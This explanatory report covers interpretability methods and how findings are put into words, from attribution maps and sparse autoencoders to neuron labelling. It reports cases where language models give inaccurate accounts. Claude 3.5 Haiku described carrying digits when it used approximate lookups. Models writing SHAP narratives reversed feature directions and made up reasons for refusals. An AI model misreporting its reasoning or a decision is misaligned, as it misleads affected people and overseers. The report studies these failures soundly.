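# From attribution maps to verbal accounts of model reasoning: how interpretability findings are put into words, and how far the words can be trusted

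## What does a sentence about a model's reasoning add to the measurements behind it?

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic units. Its designers choose the layout and the training procedure. Training then sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what each unit computes, so nobody writes them by hand. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a gap between what models do and what people know about how they do it.

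Researchers measure which inputs an output depends on, what each unit responds to, and what happens to the output when they change a unit's value. Papers, company announcements and news reports then put the resulting numbers into sentences, often using the vocabulary of human thought. For example, they say that the model "recognises" a landmark, "plans" a rhyme or "believes" that someone is testing it. Such a sentence adds to the measurement by naming something, giving it a function or describing a train of thought, and each addition needs its own evidence.

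### Activations, features, circuits and interventions

An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of a network produces on a given input. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives a simple example from a small language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text. One of its units, neuron 863, has a high activation on double quotation marks, and another, neuron 2790, has a high activation on single ones.

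Most neurons don't respond to just one kind of thing. The survey by Barez and colleagues explains that a single neuron often responds strongly to several things that people would consider unrelated. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are units or directions in a network's activations that they treat as standing for one thing. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese or Greek.

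Definitions of "feature" differ. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) defines features as interpretable properties of the input that a model represents, such as "past tense" or "sentiment". The survey's definition is stricter, requiring that a feature's activation both predict the concept and have a causal bearing on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a purely geometric definition, so further evidence is needed to show whether a feature means anything. "We found a feature" can therefore include a claim about meaning, or about causes, or neither, depending on the definition.

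A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an autoencoder as a network that learns to reproduce its own input after converting it into an internal code. The sparse kind is penalised during training when too many elements of the code are active together. Researchers feed it another model's activations, and it learns a large dictionary of directions from which it can rebuild each activation using only a few. For example, if the activation is (5, 5) and the dictionary holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the autoencoder could add five times the first entry to five times the second, or use five times (1, 1) alone. The penalty favours using (1, 1) alone because that takes one entry instead of two. The training does not reward directions that a person can read, as Šekrst and Geld point out,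 so someone has to name them afterwards.

A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that researchers identify as producing a behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections. They then searched for the smallest set of parts that could close a string with the right quotation mark. The circuit they found has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one value marks the presence of an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first value to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching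 mark.

Researchers intervene by changing an internal activation, or the situation shown to the model, and observing how the output changes. Gao and colleagues froze parts of their network at their average values. The model still performed the task to the target they had set when they froze everything outside the circuit, but it performed far worse when they froze only the circuit's few nodes. Researchers can also amplify a feature, as Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* describes. When Anthropic amplified the bridge feature and asked Claude about its physical form, the model answered that it was "the iconic bridge itself", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*.

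### Attribution maps and a worked example

An attribution map, also called a heatmap or saliency map, scores how much each pixel or word influenced an output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the usual version for text, which gives each token (a word or piece of a word) one number. When a fact-checking model judges a claim, the highest scores might fall on "Rodney", "California" and "USA".

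The simplest formula for such a score multiplies an input by its gradient:

score of input *i* = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here f is the output, xᵢ is the value of input i, and the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If f = 3x₁ − 2x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the output is 4. The gradients are 3 and −2, so the scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × (−2) = −2.

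The two scores add up to the output, 4. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) describes this complete decomposition, which holds for linear functions, as the starting point of many attribution methods. Each score also equals the drop in output when its input is set to zero. Setting x₁ to zero, for example, lowers the output by 6, from 4 to −2. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that this match holds for linear models in general.

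The gradient alone measures sensitivity, meaning how strongly the output would respond to a small change in an input. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, distinguish this from contribution, meaning how much of the present output an input accounts for. If x₁ were 0, its gradient would still be 3 but its score would be 0. The formula compares the actual input with an unstated reference in which every input is zero. This is often reasonable for pictures, since pixels near zero tend to be background. But in the chaotic toy weather system that Higgs and colleagues used as a test case, scores on the raw values are measured against an all-zero state that never occurs in the system's long-run behaviour.

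Real networks are not linear, so their input-times-gradient scores may not add up to the output. Let f = x₁x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. The output is 6, the gradients are 3 and 2, and both scores are 6. Each score correctly gives the drop in output when that input alone is removed, but the scores add up to 12 because removing either input eliminates the whole output. The formula is still a fair stand-in for more elaborate attribution methods. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for smooth enough models, any method that meets three common requirements gives input times gradient plus a remainder, which is zero when the model is linear.

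### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's "plausibility", which is how convincing it is to people, from its "faithfulness", which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that reads well but has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

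They also invent a system that shows how much the two qualities can differ. It displays a heatmap with every answer, highlighting random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the maps than without them, because they learn to distrust answers whose maps highlight punctuation. Yet none of the maps reflects how the system reached its answer. Better decisions by users therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful. A reader's approval doesn't prove it either, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

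Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to grade an explanation's faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than require perfection, because every explanation simplifies and so departs from the computation somewhere. That seems the right standard for sentences too. For example, "the circuit closes strings" can be accurate enough for Python strings and wrong for other kinds of input.

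The same question arises for the step-by-step reasoning text that many language models write, but that text is an output of the model, while this section concerns descriptions by someone who has measured the model. The two can differ. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, recount how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up approximate sums but, when asked, described carrying digits. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that some reasoning text that fails such comparisons may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

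### Four strengths of claim

Sentences about a model's internals differ in how much they add to the measurements. The field has no agreed scale for this, so this report uses its own four strengths: location (this part matters), content (it stands for X), use (the model uses X to get Y) and reasoning (the model plans, believes or reasons). The scale draws on two existing sets of distinctions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate information that a network represents from information that it uses, and whether a component has an effect from what role it plays. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into correlations, interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened in this very case). Their example is refusal. If a layer's activations predict when a model will refuse a request, refusal can be read from that layer, but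 the layer does not necessarily compute it. If changing the activations changes the refusals, the change has an effect under the tested conditions, but this does not show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism.

An imagined model sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Given "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb", it outputs "positive". A heatmap scores "superb" at +0.9, "but" at +0.4 and "thin" at −0.5, with the other words close to zero. Four people might describe the score on "but" in four ways.

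| Strength | Sentence about the heatmap |
|---|---|
| Location | The word "but" pushed this review towards "positive". |
| Content | At "but", the model represents a contrast between two judgements. |
| Use | The model uses the contrast to discount the criticism before it. |
| Reasoning | The model weighs the film's faults against its merits and concludes that the reviewer liked it. |

The location sentence stays closest to the map, but it still needs a check because the +0.4 was computed against a reference built into the formula. Jacovi and Goldberg treat heatmaps as claims about which parts of an input matter, and erasure can test such claims. One could replace "but" with "and" and see whether the score for "positive" drops. Even a clear drop would be evidence only about this review.

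The heatmap offers almost no support for the content sentence, since it scores words without showing how the model represents them. A researcher would have to look inside the model for a feature that is active when "but", "however" or "yet" joins two opposed judgements, and inactive when the same word has another function, as in "nothing but praise". Unexpected cases matter as much as expected ones, because a feature that seems to represent "coffee" may turn out to respond to coffins, as in the example that gives *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) its title. The researcher would also need a comparison with an untrained network, since some methods find plausible features even there. If the contrast feature passes these tests, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists, among the field's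 recurring errors, measuring whether a concept can be read from the activations and then reporting that the network computes it.

Testing whether the model uses the contrast feature requires an intervention inside the network, because swapping the word "but" changes everything about the word at once. The researcher would leave the review as it is, suppress the feature and measure the output. If the sentence is true, "thin" should now count for more and the score for "positive" should fall. A fall alone is weak support, since any damage to the network might produce one. Hu and colleagues recommend predictions that separate rival accounts of what a component does. In "The acting is superb, but the plot is thin", for example, the praise comes before "but", so suppressing the same feature should raise the score. General damage would be unlikely to produce both results. A null result also needs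 careful interpretation, because other components sometimes compensate when researchers disable one.

The reasoning sentence describes a process in which the model registers faults, registers merits, compares them and reaches a verdict. Evidence for it would have to show that these steps have separate internal states and that altering one of those states changes the verdict, much as researchers changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento by replacing an internal "Texas" state in a question about Dallas. The evidence would also have to rule out simpler procedures. For example, the model may follow the rule "whatever comes after 'but' decides", which fits the original review equally well. The review "The acting is dull, but the popcorn was superb" can distinguish the two procedures, because a model that weighs the merits of the film should answer "negative", while the simpler rule gives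 "positive".

Words such as "weighs" and "concludes" add meaning beyond the measurements, and readers supply much of it themselves. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish the causes that an explanation assigns to a decision from the beliefs and goals that people read into those causes. If a translation system regularly renders "doctor" in the masculine, a user may think it believes that all doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs. Interventions do not easily settle whether a model has a particular belief. Šekrst and Geld observe that when altering an internal state changes a model's choice, the state could be a belief, a representation of the task instructions, or a disposition towards a particular output, since all three would respond to the same manipulation in the same direction.

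## Can a heatmap show what a model is doing?

People who publish heatmaps usually go beyond the scores and make claims about how the model uses the bright parts, or even how it reasons about them. They have made many such claims about programs that play old Atari games. These programs are good test cases because a researcher can rearrange the game and see whether a claim still holds.

### The tunnel in Breakout

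In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and each brick disappears when hit. A gap in the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top layers. Researchers train networks, called agents, to play such games by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn points. When an agent has opened a tunnel, its heatmap can show a bright patch on the gap. It seems natural to conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

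Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested this conclusion in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019). They reasoned that if the agent responds to tunnels as such, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be about as bright on the heatmap. They used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. In one test they mirrored the wall, so that the tunnel moved to the other side while the ball and paddle stayed where they were. In another they mirrored the ball, paddle and wall together, which kept the same arrangement between them. The pattern of brightness did not carry over to the new tunnel in either test.

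They also slid the bricks sideways by varying distances. The tunnel became dimmer on the heatmap as the bricks moved left and brighter as they moved right. The paddle was on the right, so its closeness to the tunnel might have explained this. To check, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left, and the scores still depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

This result removes the map's support for a general rule about tunnels, but it doesn't prove that the agent never aims at one. The test measured brightness on the map, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could also have learned to use tunnels only on the side where it usually digs them. The experiments covered only one training method.

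Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks inside the game to produce frames that the game could draw. Most heatmap methods instead alter pixels, for example by blurring a small region and recording how the output changes. This produces frames that the game would never show, and a network's response to them may mean little. But changing the game has its own risk. Moving the player to a new position, for instance, may also change other relevant things about the situation, which the paper calls a "fat-hand" intervention.

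### Amidar and Pong

The other two case studies in Atrey and colleagues used Amidar, a game in which the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. In the heatmaps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. The agent may have used the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic and a given score could mark a point along a memorised path. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down.

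These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, often because it died early. Yet the score's brightness on the map changed over time in nearly the same way as in the unaltered game. The displayed score did affect what the agent did, as the map suggested, but the map looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or failing, so an observer could not have learned from it how the agent used the score.

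The last hypothesis came from watching the maps, where enemies seemed to get brighter as they approached the player, as if the agent were looking out for them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between brightness and distance were weak and differed in sign from enemy to enemy. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, brightness hardly changed. A second type of heatmap did show a weak correlation in the expected direction for all five enemies (between −0.19 and −0.32), but when the researchers moved the enemies, only one still showed a clear effect, and it was small. An observer could therefore have noticed a real pattern, but distance mostly did not cause it.

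In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, agents learn to follow the opponent's paddle, a simpler strategy than the one people infer from heatmaps. This works because the game moves the opponent up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. The heatmaps highlight the ball and both paddles, which, according to *HackAtari* (2024), leads observers to think that the agent has understood that it must return the ball past its opponent. But with both the ball and the opponent's paddle highlighted, a heatmap can't show which one the agent relies on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes a modified game that can, by freezing the opponent whenever the ball approaches the agent. This removes the guide that a paddle-following agent relies on, without affecting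 an agent that tracks the ball.

### How often researchers check

To find out how common such readings were, Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited one of four types of heatmap for game-playing agents. Eleven of the papers used heatmaps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and they contained 46 separate claims. Every claim relied on interpreting bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 (87%) also included an inference about something the agent had learned. Only three claims came with further evidence.

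Researchers tested two of those three claims by changing the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, they suspected that the agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet right beside it, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. The third claim was that a submarine agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. Researchers let the agent play more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation, not from collisions.

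Other claims in the survey are much harder to check. One paper reported that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and another that a racing agent "celebrates" shortly before reaching its target. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could show a "misunderstanding" to be absent. They recommend putting claims into a fixed form:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

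For Breakout, the claim in this form is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The form helps because each part of the claim can be wrong independently. The bricks may not be bright in other frames, the brightness may not follow the tunnel, or the agent may not send the ball there. "Celebrating" doesn't fit any part of the form until someone says which actions would count as celebration. Atrey and colleagues conclude that heatmaps are useful for finding hypotheses but should not serve as explanations by themselves.

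Their survey dates from 2019, but *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers still typically make heatmaps for a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

### Why highlighted words seem to have a purpose

Readers also infer motives from heatmaps of text. Jacovi and Goldberg call the causes given in an explanation "causal attribution" and the beliefs and goals that readers add "social attribution". People readily make social attributions. In a classic experiment, viewers ascribed emotions and intentions to moving geometric shapes. An explanation can be right about the causes and still mislead readers if they infer a purpose that doesn't match how the system works.

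Some text classifiers have two parts. A "selector" picks out some words of the input, and a "predictor" gives the answer from those words alone. Many researchers therefore regarded the highlighted words as a faithful explanation by construction. But a reader also assumes that the selector chose the words for a reason. The reader may take them as a summary, picked before any decision in order to inform it, or as evidence, picked afterwards to support it. The training doesn't guarantee that the selector picks words in either of these ways.

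Suppose a model is given the invented review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short". The word "Iran" pushes the selector toward a negative verdict, but the selector has learned from human examples not to highlight such words. It sends only "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". The causal statement that the predictor received only "disappointed" is true, but the reader wrongly concludes that the model put too much weight on one word of complaint. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the answer.

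The selector could also encode its decision in the positions of the highlights, for example by marking words near the start for one class and near the end for another. To test whether this is possible in real systems, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict a classifier's decision from the highlight positions alone. On film reviews with two possible classes, it was right up to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They point out that the predictor could therefore use the pattern, but that this doesn't prove it does.

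Their remedy reverses the order, so the model first answers from the full text. The selector then looks for words that are enough by themselves to lead the model to the same answer. A reader can now rightly take the highlights as evidence for the decision, but other words in the full text may have contributed just as much.

### Text that misreports the map

Programs can now write the sentences that accompany a heatmap. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, describe the process with two formulas:

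e(W, m) = S

v(W, S) = T

An explainer takes the input words and the model and produces a map with one score per word. A verbaliser then turns the words and the map into text. The verbaliser has no access to the model, so it cannot correct a map that is wrong about the model. The text can therefore be wrong about the model because it misdescribes the map or because the map itself is inaccurate. Feldhus and colleagues measured only how well the text matches the map, which they call "explainer-faithfulness".

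One study compared two ways of putting a text classifier's heatmaps into words. The first inserted the highest-scoring words into fixed sentence templates, which made the texts accurate by design but repetitive. The second gave each word and its score to GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, which wrote the explanation. Ten participants rated the GPT-3.5 texts as more helpful and easier to understand than the templates or the heatmaps. For film reviews, participants were also best at guessing the classifier's answer when they read the GPT-3.5 texts (94%, against 91% with heatmaps), but for news topics they did slightly worse with these texts than with heatmaps.

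The same texts contained more errors. In one, "good premise" became "bad premise". Another presented two of the lowest-scoring words as important. GPT-3.5 also tended to neglect high-scoring function words, which are less intuitive to readers, and often added its own associations. For film reviews, it interpreted negative scores correctly only 72.5% of the time, apparently because "negative" was also a class name. For news topics, where there was no such confusion, it always interpreted negative scores correctly.

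More recent work has concentrated on SHAP, a widely used way of scoring the inputs to a prediction from a table of data, such as a loan application. SHAP measures how much the output changes when a feature joins the others, averaged over all the combinations that it could join. In the earlier example f = x₁x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3 and a reference of zero for both, whichever input comes first adds nothing and the other adds 6. Each input therefore gets an average of 3, and the scores add up to the output. (In data tables, "feature" means a column such as income or age, and not a direction in a network's activations.)

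A SHAP table provides definite facts for checking a narrative. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, used a second language model to extract from each narrative the features' order of importance, their values, and the direction in which each one pushed the prediction. Comparing these with the table reveals mistakes. With ordinary tables, the four language models in the study got the direction right at least 96% of the time, about as often as human writers.

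The researchers then reversed every sign before passing the tables on, so that scoring goals, for example, appeared to lower a football team's chance of producing the man of the match. The models often wrote the original, sensible direction anyway, in 15% to 31% of cases depending on the model. At their usual error rates, they would have done so in about 4% of cases at most. In data on school students, the feature whose direction they most often "corrected" was the number of classes failed in the past, where the false direction is especially hard to justify. This matters because a counterintuitive score may be just what the reader needs to know about, since it could be a sign of a faulty model.

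Such errors can occur without manipulation. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) asked five language models to explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. The table gives their accuracy in percent, averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Values | Direction | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
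| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

In 86% of the errors in direction, the model presented a point in the applicant's favour as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors "plausible falsehoods". In the promotion data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini stated the reverse in 37 of 39 cases, arguing that longer experience goes with stability. When none of the top features supported the decision, some models made up a reason, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

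These errors affect some groups more than others. More women than men in the promotion data had one to five years of experience, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The two most accurate models showed no such differences, which suggests that better models will remove much of the problem.

Checking narratives against their data and revising them can also reduce errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) started with 100 narratives, about 30 of which contained at least one error. One narrative gave a student's score for going out as 5 instead of 4, reversed the effect of weekend drinking and swapped the importance of two features. An automatic checker compared each narrative with its table and sent the errors back for revision. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three narratives still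 contained errors after two rounds. Adding a critic that asked for smoother prose made the narratives less accurate about the order of feature importance on four of the five datasets.

### Maps that misreport the model

All these checks assume that the SHAP table is correct. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that their scores reflect faithfulness to the model only if the table is itself faithful. The same limit applies to *NEURON* (2026), a system that writes clinical explanations. Its narratives mention features that account for 94% of the total SHAP score, and they scored 0.79 on a measure of how much sense they make to people, compared with 0.27 for the raw SHAP scores. Neither number measures whether SHAP described the medical model correctly.

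A heatmap may not always show what a model is doing. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) compares two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, with scores derived by logic. A feature gets a high logical score if it belongs to a large share of the smallest sets of input values that guarantee a prediction whatever the other values are. Across 11 datasets, neither SHAP nor LIME came close to the logical scores. In one case, the logical method and LIME both ranked "Asian" as the most important feature, while SHAP gave it very little weight. A narrative that reported the SHAP scores perfectly would have left out the importance of this feature, which a person affected by the decision would surely want to know.

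Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different quantities. For f = x₁x₂ above, input times gradient gives each input a score of 6, while SHAP divides the total between them and gives each 3. Both numbers are correct, but "x₁ contributed 3" means something different from "without x₁, the output would fall by 6". Anyone describing the map accurately therefore has to say which quantity it shows, and few readers of a loan decision will know that there is more than one.

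For large networks, it is even harder to tell whether a map is right, because nobody knows the true reasons to compare it with. Some maps change little when researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) proposes testing explanations on the Atari console itself, in a version that works with gradient methods. The console is complex, but its workings are fully known, so researchers can check an explanation of it against the facts.

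### Testing the text against the model

Text can also be judged without using a heatmap as the standard, by whether it leads people to parts of the model that matter. In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) built texts from a classifier's internal units. Their program picks the ten neurons with the most influence on a prediction, looks up a short phrase for what each one responds to, and notes where in the image it was strongly active. GPT-4 turns this list into prose. In the text for a picture of a lake, the model "detected water" in the lower half and "noticed volcanoes and mountains" in the upper half. These verbs mean only that a neuron's activation exceeded half its maximum in that area.

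The researchers asked people to read each text and cover the parts of the image it mentioned. This changed the classifier's answer in 88% of cases, compared with 50% and 60% for two other methods that write explanations without using information about influential neurons. Other people used the texts to choose up to five neurons from a list, and switching those off changed the answer in 66% of cases, compared with about 20% for the other methods. These results support the claim that the texts point to the right places. They are weaker evidence that the phrases correctly describe what the neurons respond to, since covering the lower half of a picture would have the same effect whether a neuron responds to water or to something that often appears with it. GPT-4 added unsupported information to 8% of the texts and left something out of 44%. The researchers also warn that mistakes in selecting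 or labelling the neurons carry over into the texts.

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, instead tried to improve the explanations a language model writes along with its answer. They first trained a model to give only answers, and used its attention weights to find the most important input words. They then linked these words in a graph and trained a second model to produce both the answer and the explanation, with an added layer that passes information along the links. To test whether the explanations were faithful, they inserted random adjectives into the input. If an added word changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it.

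On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of all examples that failed this test fell from 18% to 10%. On a common-sense task, it fell by up to 12 percentage points, but only to 58%. In at least 87% of the common-sense examples where an added word changed the answer, the explanation still left such a word out. The design may be partly responsible, because the highlighted words come from the model that only gives answers, and the model that writes the explanation may rely on different ones.

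## How does a unit inside a network get its name?

The text about the lake picture relied on short phrases, such as "water", that somebody had already assigned to the classifier's neurons. Researchers now label neurons in bulk. In November 2026 *The Residual Stream*, the blog of Neuronpedia, a public website for looking inside language models, announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from the site's community. Accounts of larger mechanisms reuse such labels, so a mistake in one label can spread to many of those accounts.

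### From passages to a phrase

Researchers usually name a unit the same way whether it is a neuron or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. They run a large collection of text through the model and record the unit's activation on every token. They pick out the passages where the activation is highest and mark the tokens that activate the unit. They then show the passages to a person or to a second language model, the explainer, and ask for a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.

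EleutherAI, a research group that released open-source software for labeling units in 2024, gives an example in which the marked tokens are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Most people would label this feature "idioms", and an explainer makes the same kind of guess from the same evidence. It is given only a list of passages, with no access to the network, so its label summarizes the list and describes the unit only indirectly.

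Automated labelling goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model, and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than people's. But automation made labelling cheap. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that its software could interpret 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

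Explainers now often receive more evidence. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives the explainer the prompt that the model was processing, excerpts in which the unit fired, and the tokens that the unit makes more or less likely in the output. The explainer's instructions are to rely mainly on the excerpts, to use the output tokens only if they form a clear pattern, and to write short fragments with "no hedging". Readers of the label therefore can't tell whether the evidence for it was strong or weak.

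### What the strongest passages leave out

The passages that activate a unit most strongly are a small and unusual part of what it responds to. EleutherAI compared descriptions written from these top passages alone with descriptions written from a sample across all activation strengths. In GPT-2, the descriptions written from top passages alone were narrow and fitted the weaker activations badly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic that responds more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The weaker activations may even belong to another concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that when one neuron responds to several concepts, each tends to have its own range of activation strengths, with little overlap.

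A single phrase cannot describe every neuron. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and another that responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages. *DUNE* splits each neuron into about 20 subunits with more specific patterns. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead uses several language-model agents to group the passages a neuron responds to and write a separate description for each group.

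Top passages also don't show where the unit is inactive. EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" fits every passage on the list, but the feature doesn't fire on "the bus stop". An explainer can discover this only if its input also includes passages that contain the word but don't activate the feature.

Finally, a list of passages shows what comes before an activation but not what the activation does afterwards. One feature in a model called Pythia fired on various function words and punctuation marks, and the explainer found no interesting pattern in the words before them. But the ten tokens that the feature promoted most were all forms of "she" and "her". EleutherAI concluded from these tokens that the feature promotes gendered pronouns.

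### One neuron in several corpora

A list of top passages can also look consistent for reasons that have little to do with the unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model whose final layer represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each number as the activation of a neuron. They used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of online novels.

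Neuron 221 seemed to stand for something different in each of three datasets. On the Quora questions, it fired most strongly when someone asked about the meaning of a song, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. On one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most started with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

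To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a mixture of all the neurons in arbitrary proportions), or randomly drawn sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether it held top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
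|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, so a clear pattern for a neuron is no evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent something. The patterns also depended on the corpus, and neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora.

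Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects have similar activations, so the ten most extreme sentences in almost any direction are likely to be close together and share a subject. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences at the extreme of a given direction can have a different subject in each corpus. Similarly, a list of Norway's northernmost towns would contain many fishing ports and a list of Italy's would contain Alpine villages, although "north" doesn't mean "fishing port" or "Alpine village". The annotators added to the problem because some found patterns far more readily than others, with the most generous recording 1.6 patterns per direction and the strictest 0.56.

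The same study did find some stable meanings. The researchers checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs within a single corpus, but of only 1.9% in all four corpora, which is still far more than chance would produce. A label is therefore best tested on a corpus that wasn't used to write it. These rates may not apply to current labels, because the experiment used one number per sentence, while current methods usually mark individual tokens.

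### Naming a unit by its effect

Researchers can also name a unit by what it does to the model's output, rather than by what makes it fire. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it made the model write more about war. Each description is incomplete on its own, but together they suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

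They propose two ways to obtain an output-based description. The cheaper one, VocabProj, uses the matrix with which the model itself turns its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

w = W_U × LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is a rescaling step, W_U is the model's matrix and w is the resulting list of scores. In a toy version without the rescaling, v = (1, 2) and the matrix has the rows (1, 3) for "war", (2, −1) for "table" and (−1, −1) for "peace". The score for "war" is 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. "Table" gets 0 and "peace" gets −3, so this feature promotes "war" and suppresses "peace". In the full method, an explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a description of the feature.

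This calculation gives the feature's direct effect from the weights, without running the model on any text. In the second method, TokenChange, the researchers run 32 random snippets of text through the model, run them again with the feature fixed at a high value, and list the tokens whose scores changed most.

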